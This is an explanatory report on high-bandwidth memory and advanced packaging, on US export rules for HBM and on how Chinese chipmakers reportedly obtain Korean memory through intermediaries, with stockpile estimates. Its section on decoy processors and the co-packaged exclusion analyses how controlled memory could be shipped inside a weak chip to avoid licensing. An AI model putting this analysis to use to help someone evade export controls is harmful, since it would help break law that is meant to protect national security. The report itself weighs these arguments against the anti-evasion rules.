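# How Chinese chipmakers obtain high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging through intermediaries

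## What are HBM and advanced packaging?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies mounted right beside a processor. A die is a single piece of silicon with a circuit on it. The short distance and the very large number of connections let data move between memory and processor far faster than with ordinary memory. Every major maker of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, now uses HBM. Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins memory and processor into one component.

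Chinese companies design their own accelerators, the best known of which are Huawei's Ascend chips, but they have relied mainly on South Korean HBM. The United States barred the sale of that memory to China in December 2024. By several accounts, it has still reached Chinese chipmakers through intermediaries, meaning any firm or person between the maker of a controlled part and its Chinese user. The way the industry builds accelerators gives intermediaries many opportunities to take part.

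### How a stack is built

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the working memory in laptops and servers. Ordinary DRAM chips sit on a circuit board some distance from the processor, and the lines that link them take up so much space that designers can fit only a limited number. HBM gets around this limit by stacking DRAM dies. The maker etches thousands of microscopic holes through each die, fills them with copper and thins the silicon. The resulting vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry signals through the stack. SK Hynix, the South Korean firm that began developing HBM in 2009, says few companies were then willing to take the risk of using these vias.

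An HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, which passes data between the DRAM above it and the processor beside it. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes stacks with eight or 12 DRAM layers over one base die. A teardown of one Samsung part, TechInsights' *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, describes 12 DRAM dies joined by vias and tiny solder bumps.

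Successive generations have mostly kept this structure and raised its speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists the peak speed of a single stack as 461 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for HBM2E (2019), 819 GB/s for HBM3 (2022) and 1,254 GB/s for HBM3E (2023). All three use 1,024 data connections. HBM4, new in 2026, doubles the connections and reaches 2,048 GB/s. Maximum capacity per stack has also grown, from 24 GB in HBM2E to 48 GB in HBM3E. For comparison, the paper lists 51 GB/s for an ordinary 64 GB server memory module.

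The industry sells HBM by the stack, so it makes sense to count supply in stacks. Journalists often write "HBM chip", which could mean a stack or one of the dies inside it, and the two counts differ by a factor of eight or more.

Very few companies can make HBM. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes 97% of HBM wafer production to South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, is still trying to catch up.

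### How memory and logic become one package

An accelerator does its computing on a piece of silicon called the logic die. Connecting the logic die to an HBM stack takes more than a thousand data wires in a gap of a few millimetres, which is more than any circuit board can fit in that space. Both parts therefore sit on an interposer, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes as usually a passive slab of silicon with dense copper routing. A passive interposer carries signals but does no computing. The interposer sits on a package substrate, which connects the whole assembly to the circuit board.

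An interposer can also connect several logic dies side by side. Designers do this to get more computing power, because a single die cannot grow much beyond about 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package.

This kind of packaging is named after CoWoS, a process from the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, but "CoWoS-class" also covers rivals' equivalents. Intel's equivalent, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Digital Citizen's *SK Hynix Details Next Generation HBM Packaging With Hybrid Bonding* lists EMIB among the options SK Hynix is exploring for future HBM. Packaging houses (OSATs), which assemble and test chips for other companies under contract, also attach HBM to processors. Some of them operate in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. Mainland China also has large packaging houses,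 including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and Epoch AI counts packaging among China's relative strengths.

Packaging wastes some working chips, because if one connection fails, the manufacturer may lose a good logic die and all the memory around it. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, and AI Frontiers uses 70% in a similar calculation. Neither figure was measured on a Chinese packaging line. At 80%, each working accelerator with eight HBM stacks takes ten stacks to produce on average, unless the manufacturer salvages memory from failed packages.

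### Why bandwidth limits AI work

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes the entire prompt at once. During decode, it writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as often "compute bound", meaning that the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the data. Decode is memory bound, because the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory again for every new token. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the accelerator uses the weights it loads for a token in that step only, and its arithmetic units then sit idle until more data arrives.

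A small model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB. An accelerator must read all the weights to generate each token. With 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, that takes 10 milliseconds, so one user can receive at most 100 tokens a second. At 4 TB/s the limit is 250, and faster arithmetic would not raise either limit.

Operators reduce the problem by serving many users in a batch, so that one pass over the weights can produce a token for each user. Batching has limits because each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the accelerator must reread at every step. In long conversations, the cache can grow as large as the weights or larger.

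Chips do not always reach their peak memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed decode on four Nvidia processors running models of 7 to 8 billion weights for one user at a time. The slowest, the L4, achieved about 81% of its peak bandwidth. The H100, which has eleven times the L4's peak bandwidth, achieved 27%. The test covers the sort of work a robot or a single device might do, while large data centres mostly run batches, so it does not overturn the general point that bandwidth matters. But doubling a chip's HBM bandwidth need not double its speed.

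Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than processor speed. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors at 64-bit precision rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Substitutes for HBM have not worked well for large models. Cerebras and Groq, two American chip companies, relied on memory built into the processor itself, but both later had to add external DRAM when models outgrew that memory.

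### The memory in Huawei's Ascend accelerators

Huawei has designed its current chip range around the difference between prefill and decode. In September 2025, Huawei executive Eric Xu announced two chips with the same logic die but different memory. The 950PR is meant for prefill and recommendation systems, which need less bandwidth, and the 950DT is meant for decode and training (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*).

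*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on Huawei's 384-accelerator system, describes the system's Ascend 910C package as two compute dies sharing eight memory stacks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the package's memory capacity and bandwidth. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* collects figures for the 950 series from Huawei's white paper and speeches, and a Huawei server listing confirms a 950DT with less memory than the version Xu presented. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) gives specifications for the planned 960DT.

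| Model | Memory | Bandwidth | HBM stacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 64 GB | not given | 4, if each holds 16 GB | Epoch AI |
| 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 8 | Tom's Hardware; *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* |
| 950PR | 128 GB (lesser version 112 GB) | 1.6 TB/s (1.4 TB/s) | possibly none | Lockwood; Epoch AI |
| 950DT | 144 GB or 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 4 in the 96 GB version | Xu; Huawei; Epoch AI |
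| 960DT (due early 2027) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | not known | ServerNews |

Xu called the 950PR's memory a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own. Epoch AI thinks it is probably something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of DRAM, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The photograph's origin is uncertain, so it isn't conclusive, but the 950PR also has half the bandwidth of the older 910C at the same capacity, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view.

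The 960DT figures are also uncertain. Lockwood could not trace the source of the 288 GB figure. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* had listed the same capacity and bandwidth for the Ascend 960 a year earlier, but Xu promised only twice the bandwidth of the 950 chips in the speech, which would be 8 TB/s.

Dividing each chip's total memory capacity and bandwidth by its number of stacks shows which generation of HBM it needs. The 910C gets 16 GB of capacity and 400 GB/s of bandwidth from each of its eight stacks, which HBM2E can provide. The 96 GB version of the 950DT needs 24 GB and 1 TB/s from each of its four stacks. By Ma and Patterson's figures, that requires HBM3E, though Epoch AI puts the minimum slightly lower, at HBM3-class memory. The 960DT would need at least eight HBM3E stacks to reach 9.6 TB/s. Stockpiled HBM2E therefore can't be used to make these newer decode chips.

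### From design to finished card

Production of a 910C starts with HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, which designs the logic die and chooses how many memory stacks will surround it and which generation of memory they will use. Some companies hand part of this work to a design-service firm, which turns the customer's plan into files that a factory can use and may also place the manufacturing orders.

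A foundry then makes the logic dies on silicon wafers. Epoch AI reports that TSMC made many of the 910C's logic dies and expects the 950 series to rely much more on SMIC, the leading foundry in mainland China.

A memory maker produces the HBM in a different factory from the logic die, usually in a different country, and doesn't need to know what the logic die looks like. According to the trade site ServeTheHome, SK Hynix tests each stack before it reaches an interposer, so that a bad one does not ruin an expensive package. In conference slides, SK Hynix's Tran calls the product a "known good stacked die", sold for someone else to build in. Large customers can buy directly from the memory maker, while others go through a distributor.

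Logic dies and HBM stacks are first combined at the packaging stage, either on a foundry's own line or at a packaging house. Workers mount both on an interposer, attach the interposer to a substrate and test the finished package. The accelerator designer or a server company then solders the package to a card or board. One of Huawei's servers holds eight 950DT accelerators.

HBM is easy to divert because it is made separately from the logic die and joined to it only late in production. A logic die is useful only in the product it was designed for, but an HBM stack arrives finished and tested, follows an industry standard, and works in any accelerator designed for its generation and capacity. HBM is also valuable for its size. AI Frontiers estimates that it accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. Because HBM is a separate product, a government can also restrict it as an item in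 its own right.

An intermediary can enter at almost any of these handovers. At the foundry, one company can order wafers that another will use. Epoch AI says Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC this way in 2024. A distributor can resell HBM stacks to a buyer the memory maker never deals with. A design firm can order HBM for a chip of its own that it has no real interest in. Packaging houses work on parts that customers send them and may know little about where the finished goods will end up.

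Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, summarises an investigation by The Information, which spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and others familiar with Huawei's supply chain. One smuggler reportedly runs a chip design firm and has packaging firms outside mainland China attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to its processors. Couriers and brokers reportedly handle the goods from there. The Information also reported that Huawei has asked some customers to find HBM themselves. If that is right, some accelerator buyers also have to find and buy memory through brokers. Stan adds that The Next Web, which published the summary, has not independently verified any of this.

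## What do the export rules forbid and allow?

Whether an intermediary in the HBM trade breaks American law depends mainly on *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, announced this rule on 2 December 2024 and gave sellers until 31 December to comply with the parts on HBM. Goods already on their way to port on 6 January 2025 had until 3 February to complete the journey.

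BIS explained that Chinese-designed AI chips depend on imported HBM, so restricting the memory would slow China's efforts to produce its own accelerators. The rule therefore controls HBM whichever Chinese company buys it. Older rules had already restricted sales to Huawei specifically, and a shipment can comply with one of these controls and still violate the other.

### Which memory the rule covers

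BIS put HBM on the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of restricted goods, as entry 3A090.c. The entry covers HBM stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2, calculated by dividing bandwidth in gigabytes per second by area in square millimetres. BIS chose density over bandwidth alone so that chip designers could not get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks. The entry also covers DRAM that does not follow the industry's HBM standards if its density is high enough.

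The rule doesn't list stack areas, so the table below uses rough dimensions of commercial stacks. The bandwidths are Ma and Patterson's peak figures, except for HBM2, an older generation whose 1,024 connections each run at 2 to 2.4 gigabits per second.

| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
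| HBM2 | 256–307 | 92 | 2.8–3.3 | 128–154 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | 231 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 121 | 10.4 | 627 |

An HBM2E stack is at about twice the limit. The areas are approximate, but the stack would have to be more than double the size used here to fall below the limit. BIS wrote that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded it.

The rule covers HBM2E. SemiAnalysis has been inconsistent on this, treating HBM2E as banned in one place and describing the rule as covering only better memory in another. The difference matters for Huawei because the capacity and bandwidth of its Ascend 910C are consistent with HBM2E.

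A second number in the rule may have added to the confusion. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gave the limit as 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, while noting that the stack areas behind the calculation were unknown. That figure is the ceiling for a licence exception, and HBM2E exceeds it too.

### How the rule reaches memory made in South Korea

US law does not normally govern a chip that a South Korean company makes at home and sells to a Chinese customer. BIS claims authority over such sales through its foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Each rule covers a different combination of goods, buyers and destinations. The advanced computing rule is the relevant one for HBM.

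A foreign-made stack can fall under that rule in two ways. It may be the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as a controlled design program. Or it may come from a factory in which a major piece of equipment is itself the product of US technology, even if a foreign company built the equipment. The second test is very easy to meet. BIS wrote, when explaining a similar provision for chipmaking tools, that it presumes at least one qualifying US tool was used to make any integrated circuit.

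BIS exempted shipments of some chipmaking equipment from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea is not among them, and the HBM control has no such country exemption.

A seller needs a licence to ship any stack under US jurisdiction to Macau or to a country in BIS's Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Moving the stack from one user to another inside China also needs a licence.

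Sales elsewhere also need a licence if the seller knows that the stack is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that BIS confirmed on 31 May that sales of finished accelerators to Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences, and that Trump administration officials disagreed over whether the rules had ever allowed such sales without a licence. The December 2024 text already stated this requirement for HBM.

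A sale to a Taiwanese-owned distributor in Taiwan, by contrast, needs no licence unless the seller knows that the memory is for a Chinese company or some other restricted use. The distributor needs a licence if it then sends the memory to China. The memory maker's liability depends largely on what it knew, or had reason to know, when it made the sale. An intermediary is therefore useful to a Chinese buyer because the memory maker's sale to the intermediary can be legal when a direct sale to the buyer would not be.

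BIS reviews HBM licence applications for Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. This is close to a ban. BIS applies a presumption of approval for companies that operate in China but have their headquarters and ultimate parent outside the restricted countries.

### What the licence exception allows

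The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* also allows some HBM to enter China without an individual licence. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of friendly countries that includes South Korea, and must not have a Chinese parent. The memory's density must be below 3.3, which rules out HBM2E and everything newer. By the table's figures, the slower HBM2 stacks qualify and the fastest are right at the limit.

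To qualify for the exception, the company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. Sales to distributors do not qualify, and the only middlemen allowed in shipping are freight and customs agents that the packaging site has hired. The exception does not cover packaging at a Chinese facility that produces advanced chips.

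If the packaging house is American or from an allied country, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the named designer. Any other packaging house must return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before doing further business with the designer or packaging house. If the exporter can't resolve it, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it. With either kind of packaging house, the finished chip must generally be too weak to count as a controlled AI chip.

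BIS designed these conditions to guard against much the same methods that smugglers reportedly use. It wrote that shipments through distributors carry a greater risk of diversion. But exporters have to meet the conditions only when they use the exception to send memory to a place or buyer that would otherwise require a licence. A Korean seller needs no licence to ship HBM to a Taiwanese packaging house for a Taiwanese customer, so this exception does not require anyone to count the stacks sent to the packaging house and those that come back.

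A separate temporary general licence, valid until 31 December 2026, is meant for foreign companies that assemble and test controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere. It also covers HBM used in products outside the controlled computing categories, a provision BIS intended for consumer electronics.

### The co-packaged exclusion

The rules described so far apply to HBM shipped as a separate item. A technical note to entry 3A090.c, the co-packaged exclusion, may exempt HBM from the HBM control once it has been joined to a processor. AI Frontiers counts loopholes in the HBM controls among the reasons Chinese companies could still acquire the memory a year after the rule.

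The exclusion applies to "co-packaged integrated circuits" that contain both HBM and a logic chip in one package. An HBM stack and a processor mounted separately on a circuit board would not qualify. The note sets no minimum size, speed or price for the logic chip.

It does require that "the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". The test is whether the package as a whole mainly computes or mainly does something else, such as store data. BIS did not define "dominant" or say how to measure it. An exporter could reasonably consider share of silicon area, share of cost or what the product does in use, and these could give different answers. HBM makes up so much of the cost of an ordinary AI chip that a test based on cost alone would produce odd results even for products not designed to evade the rules.

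The note's next sentence puts packages back under the HBM control if their memory is "permanently affixed to a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface" and that chip also contains the circuits that send and receive signals. Without this qualification, a seller might argue that every ordinary stack combines memory and logic because it has a base die.

BIS said it excluded HBM already inside a larger product because it was concerned about HBM exported as a "stand-alone commodity" and considered the controls on the larger product sufficient. This reasoning assumes that the memory will stay in that product.

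### Three shipments to a Chinese buyer

A Korean company that wants to sell a bare HBM3E stack to a chip designer in Shanghai has to apply for a licence, because the stack's density is about five times the threshold and the stack is too fast for the licence exception. BIS will presumably refuse the application.

If the same stack is in a package with a weak processor, and the package's dominant function is processing, the exporter classifies the package by the processor's performance. BIS uses a score called total processing performance, which is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 800. Entry 3A090 does not cover processors that score below 1,600, and the number of HBM stacks in the package does not affect the score. The exporter can therefore send the package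 to most Chinese buyers without the licence that the bare stack would need, unless some other restriction applies to the buyer or the use. If the dominant function is not processing, the exclusion does not apply and the exporter has to test the package as HBM.

The HBM control doesn't cover powerful accelerators either, but the processor controls do. Any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000.

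In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased licensing for some of these accelerators by moving to case-by-case review for commercially available chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of total memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which has six stacks of HBM3E and about 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth, is within both limits. An application to send China six HBM3E stacks in an H200 is therefore considered on its merits, while an application for one bare stack faces a presumption of denial. This difference makes sense if the aim is to stop China building its own accelerators, since the buyer of an H200 gets a finished American product, but it makes less sense if the buyer can remove the memory and reuse it.

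### Huawei's earlier restrictions

The US restricted memory sales to Huawei long before December 2024. BIS added the company to its Entity List in May 2019, which means nobody may send it goods covered by US export regulations without a licence. These include many ordinary goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. Huawei could still buy many chips made outside the US until 2020, when BIS restricted most of those sales with a special foreign direct product rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates.

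Unlike the advanced computing rule, the Huawei rule can apply to a foreign-made chip of any performance, provided the chip was made with the relevant US technology or equipment and the seller knows of Huawei's involvement. Huawei may be a party to the sale, or the chip may be going into something that Huawei makes or orders. A low-performance processor carrying HBM can therefore need a licence even if it passes the dominant-function test.

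The 2024 HBM control instead depends on the product and applies to every Chinese buyer. Before it took effect, a Chinese distributor or chip designer with no connection to Huawei could legally buy HBM from South Korea, and Huawei had to obtain memory from such companies without the South Korean seller finding out. Since 31 December 2024 those companies have needed licences themselves, so a smuggler has had to buy through a non-Chinese company or disguise the memory as something else.

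In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended this rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Unless BIS prolongs the suspension, sellers will again have to check who owns a buyer after that date, as well as whether the buyer itself is listed.

### Would a package built to be taken apart qualify?

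A decoy processor is a weak chip whose only purpose is to carry HBM across a border under the processor's classification. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* calls such packages "legal exports" in its headline. That may be correct under the classification rules, but it doesn't account for several other rules.

The exporter has a respectable argument that the exclusion covers the package. The exclusion refers to the package's function and doesn't mention the buyer's intentions. If the processor can run programs, the package's function is arguably processing, even if it processes poorly. BIS could have set a minimum performance or a maximum ratio of memory to computing power, but it did neither.

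An exporter may have a second argument, based on the definition of density. When a stack is inside a package, the exporter has to divide the bandwidth by the area of the whole package. Four HBM2E stacks provide about 1,840 GB/s, which in a package 50 millimetres square is 0.7 GB/s per square millimetre, far below the threshold. On a literal reading, the package would then fall outside 3A090.c even if its dominant function were memory. BIS could reply that "package" means the memory's own package, not a larger assembly around it. The literal reading would make the dominant-function test almost irrelevant, which is a good reason to doubt that BIS intended that reading.

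The argument against the exporter is that the word "dominant" must exclude some packages. If the processor will never run, or is too weak to make real use of the memory beside it, the package is hard to describe as mainly a processor. The qualification about control interfaces also suggests that BIS did not want a token piece of logic to exempt the memory from control. A dummy chip would probably fail the test, but a cheap, working processor that someone could plausibly sell as a product has a much better chance of passing.

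Even a successful argument would cover only the finished package, and the memory first goes to the packaging house as bare HBM. If the seller knows that the stacks are for a company with its headquarters or parent in China, the sale needs a licence even if the packaging house is in Taiwan or South Korea. So which design firm orders the memory may matter more than how well its chip performs.

Section 764.2(h) of the export regulations also prohibits any transaction or other action taken with intent to evade them. A plan to buy controlled memory stacks, attach them to an unwanted chip and remove them in China fits that description well. Section 764.2(e) prohibits dealing in goods with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. It could apply to a broker or packaging house that did not help devise the scheme.

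Knowledge under these regulations includes having reason to know, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding questions. The December 2024 rule added eight "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead. In one, the final owner of the goods is unclear because a distributor placed the order. In another, a new customer asks for something the seller designed for a company now on the Entity List. In a third, a factory orders equipment more advanced than it should need. This flag covers chipmaking tools, but an order to put expensive HBM beside a very weak processor should raise similar suspicion.

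Both general prohibitions are harder to enforce than a product threshold. A customs officer can check a stack's model number against a list, but proving evasion requires showing intent, which may take messages, payment records or evidence that someone removed the memory after delivery. Exporters must also mark HBM as 3A090.c on the commercial invoice, but the invoice for a package classified as a processor has no such mark.

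### Changes up to December 2026

BIS has amended its chip rules several times since 2024. Its January 2025 rule on foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), also revised entry 3A090. BIS corrected the entry the following month.

The latest major change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement does not cover HBM. The rule also keeps the worldwide scope of the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, so Korean HBM can still fall under US jurisdiction when shipped to a third country. Packaging houses now have fewer ways to show that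 an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip. That check might not apply to a decoy made with older technology, and the law firm's list of the main changes includes none to the co-packaged exclusion.

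## How much Korean HBM was stockpiled before the ban?

In 2024, before the US ban took effect, Chinese companies bought far more South Korean HBM than Chinese accelerators used. This makes later smuggling harder to measure, because a Samsung stack in an Ascend chip built in 2025 may have entered China legally in 2024.

The most widely repeated estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put the stockpile at 13 million stacks and named Samsung as the largest supplier. Five months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) attributed 11.4 million stacks to Samsung and the remaining 1.6 million to other suppliers and routes. Samsung's total included 7 million stacks supplied in December 2024, between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. SemiAnalysis cites itself as the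 source of these figures.

An Ascend 910C holds eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.625 million chips, which SemiAnalysis rounds to 1.6 million. This assumes that packaging wastes no memory. If only 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the same stockpile yields 1.3 million.

AI Frontiers gives the same total but divides it differently, with 7 million Samsung stacks in the final month and 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled from Samsung. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Samsung supplied only 4.4 million stacks outside that month. The two accounts agree if the 6 million also includes the 1.6 million from other suppliers and routes. Epoch AI also starts from about 13 million stacks, which it describes as largely eight-layer, 16 GB HBM2E. All three totals probably come from one estimate, so their agreement adds little evidence for the total.

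AI Frontiers' value of "over $1 billion" covers only the 7 million stacks from the final month, or at least about $143 per stack. For a 16 GB stack, that is about $9 per gigabyte. Epoch AI assumes $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM, or $240 per stack. That price is probably too high for older memory bought legally in 2024, but it can serve as an upper estimate.

| Quantity | Stacks | Value at $143 a stack | Value at $240 a stack | 910Cs, with no packaging losses |
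|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, final month | 7 million | $1.0 billion | $1.7 billion | 0.88 million |
| Samsung, total | 11.4 million | $1.6 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.43 million |
| All sources | 13 million | $1.9 billion | $3.1 billion | 1.63 million |

### Why Samsung sold so much to China

Samsung had trouble selling HBM to the American companies that buy most of it. SK Hynix was Nvidia's main supplier, while Samsung struggled to meet Nvidia's requirements, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* (2025). In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Samsung would have to "engineer a new design". The Korea Times (2025) attributed a disappointing quarterly profit in Samsung's chip business to the company's slow move into HBM.

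Chinese buyers had few alternatives to Samsung for HBM. An August 2024 Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, published by Dawn as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), reported that Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023 and that SK Hynix had sold all its output for 2024 and almost all for 2025. According to the story, Chinese demand was mostly for HBM2E, two generations behind the best memory available. Samsung could supply it, and Western accelerator makers had largely moved on to newer memory.

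One of the sources said China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* puts the share at 20% for the whole year, the same figure analysts gave Reuters in January 2025.

Wang also estimates that Chinese accelerators used only about 1% of the HBM consumed worldwide in 2024. Samsung had 41% of HBM shipments in the second quarter of that year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Samsung’s Q2 2025 Memory Performance Disappoints but Signals H2 Recovery* (2025). A fifth of Samsung's sales would therefore be roughly 8% of the world market. This calculation mixes revenue with shipments, but a gap between 8% bought and 1% used is hard to explain without stockpiling. Samsung's share fell to 17% a year later, and Counterpoint Research names the loss of Chinese sales as one of the main reasons.

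### How much warning buyers had

AI Frontiers says the US government signalled the HBM controls for nine months before imposing them, which would put the first signals in about March 2024. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's chief executive, makes the same complaint in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*.

*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the first press reports that new controls would probably target HBM to late July 2024, a little over four months before the rule. But American commentators had already named HBM as a logical next target by February, and CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make its own that month. Dawn's sources said Chinese purchases of Samsung HBM had also risen since early 2024. Much of the buying therefore probably began because Chinese companies guessed that the US would restrict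 HBM, and the leaks that summer confirmed their guess.

By early August the buyers included Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, satellite manufacturers and start-ups. Huawei had similarly built up a multi-year stock of important American chips before the 2020 restrictions.

The US had reasons to delay. CSIS says that time to stockpile limits the damage to American sellers and their Chinese customers, and AI Frontiers accepts that moving quickly loses some allied support. Both still think the US waited too long. A second CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, compares the result to a debate over a surprise attack that ended in the compromise of "attacking without the surprise".

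### Did Samsung ship 7 million stacks in a month?

Shipments probably surged at the end of 2024, but 7 million stacks in one month is hard to reconcile with Samsung's production.

Samsung could not have made the memory in response to the announcement. TrendForce (2024), a market research firm, says an HBM stack takes more than two quarters to make, from starting the wafer to final packaging. Whatever Samsung shipped in December must have been in production by about June, before the first press reports of the controls. A sudden surge would have had to come from inventory or orders already close to completion.

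By a rough estimate, an inventory of seven million stacks would have been more than Samsung could make in a month. TrendForce expected Samsung to have capacity for about 130,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2024. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 580 dies of 110 square millimetres, roughly the size used in HBM2E. If two-thirds of them end up in working eight-layer stacks, each wafer yields about 48 stacks, and Samsung could make about 6.3 million a month if it used every wafer for HBM2E. The two-thirds figure is an assumption, but with no defects the limit would be about 9.4 million a month.

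Samsung, however, said on an earnings call that it expected advanced HBM to make up half of its HBM sales volume in the first half of 2024 and 90% in the second, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "HBM Sales Volume Sets Record... 4Q Up 3.5x YoY"*. If older memory took up only a tenth of the capacity, 7 million stacks would be about 11 months of production. Samsung's difficulties with Nvidia may have left it with more of the older product than planned, but it would still have needed to set aside several months' output for China.

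A simpler explanation may be that Samsung exported the 7 million stacks over a quarter rather than a month. Patel and colleagues give the figure for one month in SemiAnalysis, but a few sentences later they write that Samsung exported as much as possible to China "in that one quarter". Spread over a quarter, 7 million stacks would be 2.3 million a month, a little over a third of the estimated capacity. That is a large share for one country's customers, but Samsung could have supplied it.

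Samsung's total sales in China can't show how much HBM was stockpiled, because they include phones, televisions and every kind of chip. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) puts them at 64.93 trillion won ($47.6 billion), up 53.9% on 2023. At the prices in the table, even the full 11.4 million stacks would make up only 3% to 6% of that total.

Samsung's HBM revenue is a better check, though it can only be estimated roughly. A TrendForce forecast in The Asia Business Daily's *TrendForce "HBM Share in DRAM Sales to Rise to 20% This Year"* implies a world HBM market of about $16.9 billion in 2024. If Samsung's share of revenue matched its 41% of shipments, it earned about $6.9 billion from HBM. China would account for $1.4 billion of that at a 20% share, or $2.1 billion at 30%. The 11.4 million stacks would have cost between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion,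 so SemiAnalysis's total for Samsung is possible, particularly if the stacks were cheap.

The figure for the final month is harder to reconcile with these estimates. At the 20% share, seven million stacks for over $1 billion would account for most of the year's HBM revenue from China. A share of 30% in the first half and 20% for the year also implies less than 20% in the second half, a decline rather than a late surge. However, Wang published the 20% estimate in December, too early to include that month's shipments.

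Korean trade data show strong chip exports in December but not where the HBM went. Exports reached a monthly record of $14.5 billion, up 31.5% on a year earlier, which KED Global's *Korea’s 2024 exports hit all-time high, driven by chips, shipments to China* attributes to HBM and DDR5, a type of ordinary server memory. Seven million stacks would be worth 7% to 12% of that total. However, the statistics group HBM with mobile memory, according to a later KED Global report. Exports to Taiwan in this combined category fell from $2.03 billion in December to $994 million in January, but most HBM sent to Taiwan is for TSMC to package for customers such as Nvidia.

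Export figures by destination do not show a surge to China either. Asia News Network's *South Korea's chip exports to China slow amid surge in Taiwan shipments* reports that mainland China's share of Korean chip exports fell from 40.2% in 2020 to 33.3% in 2024. A trend over four years could easily hide a single month's HBM shipments.

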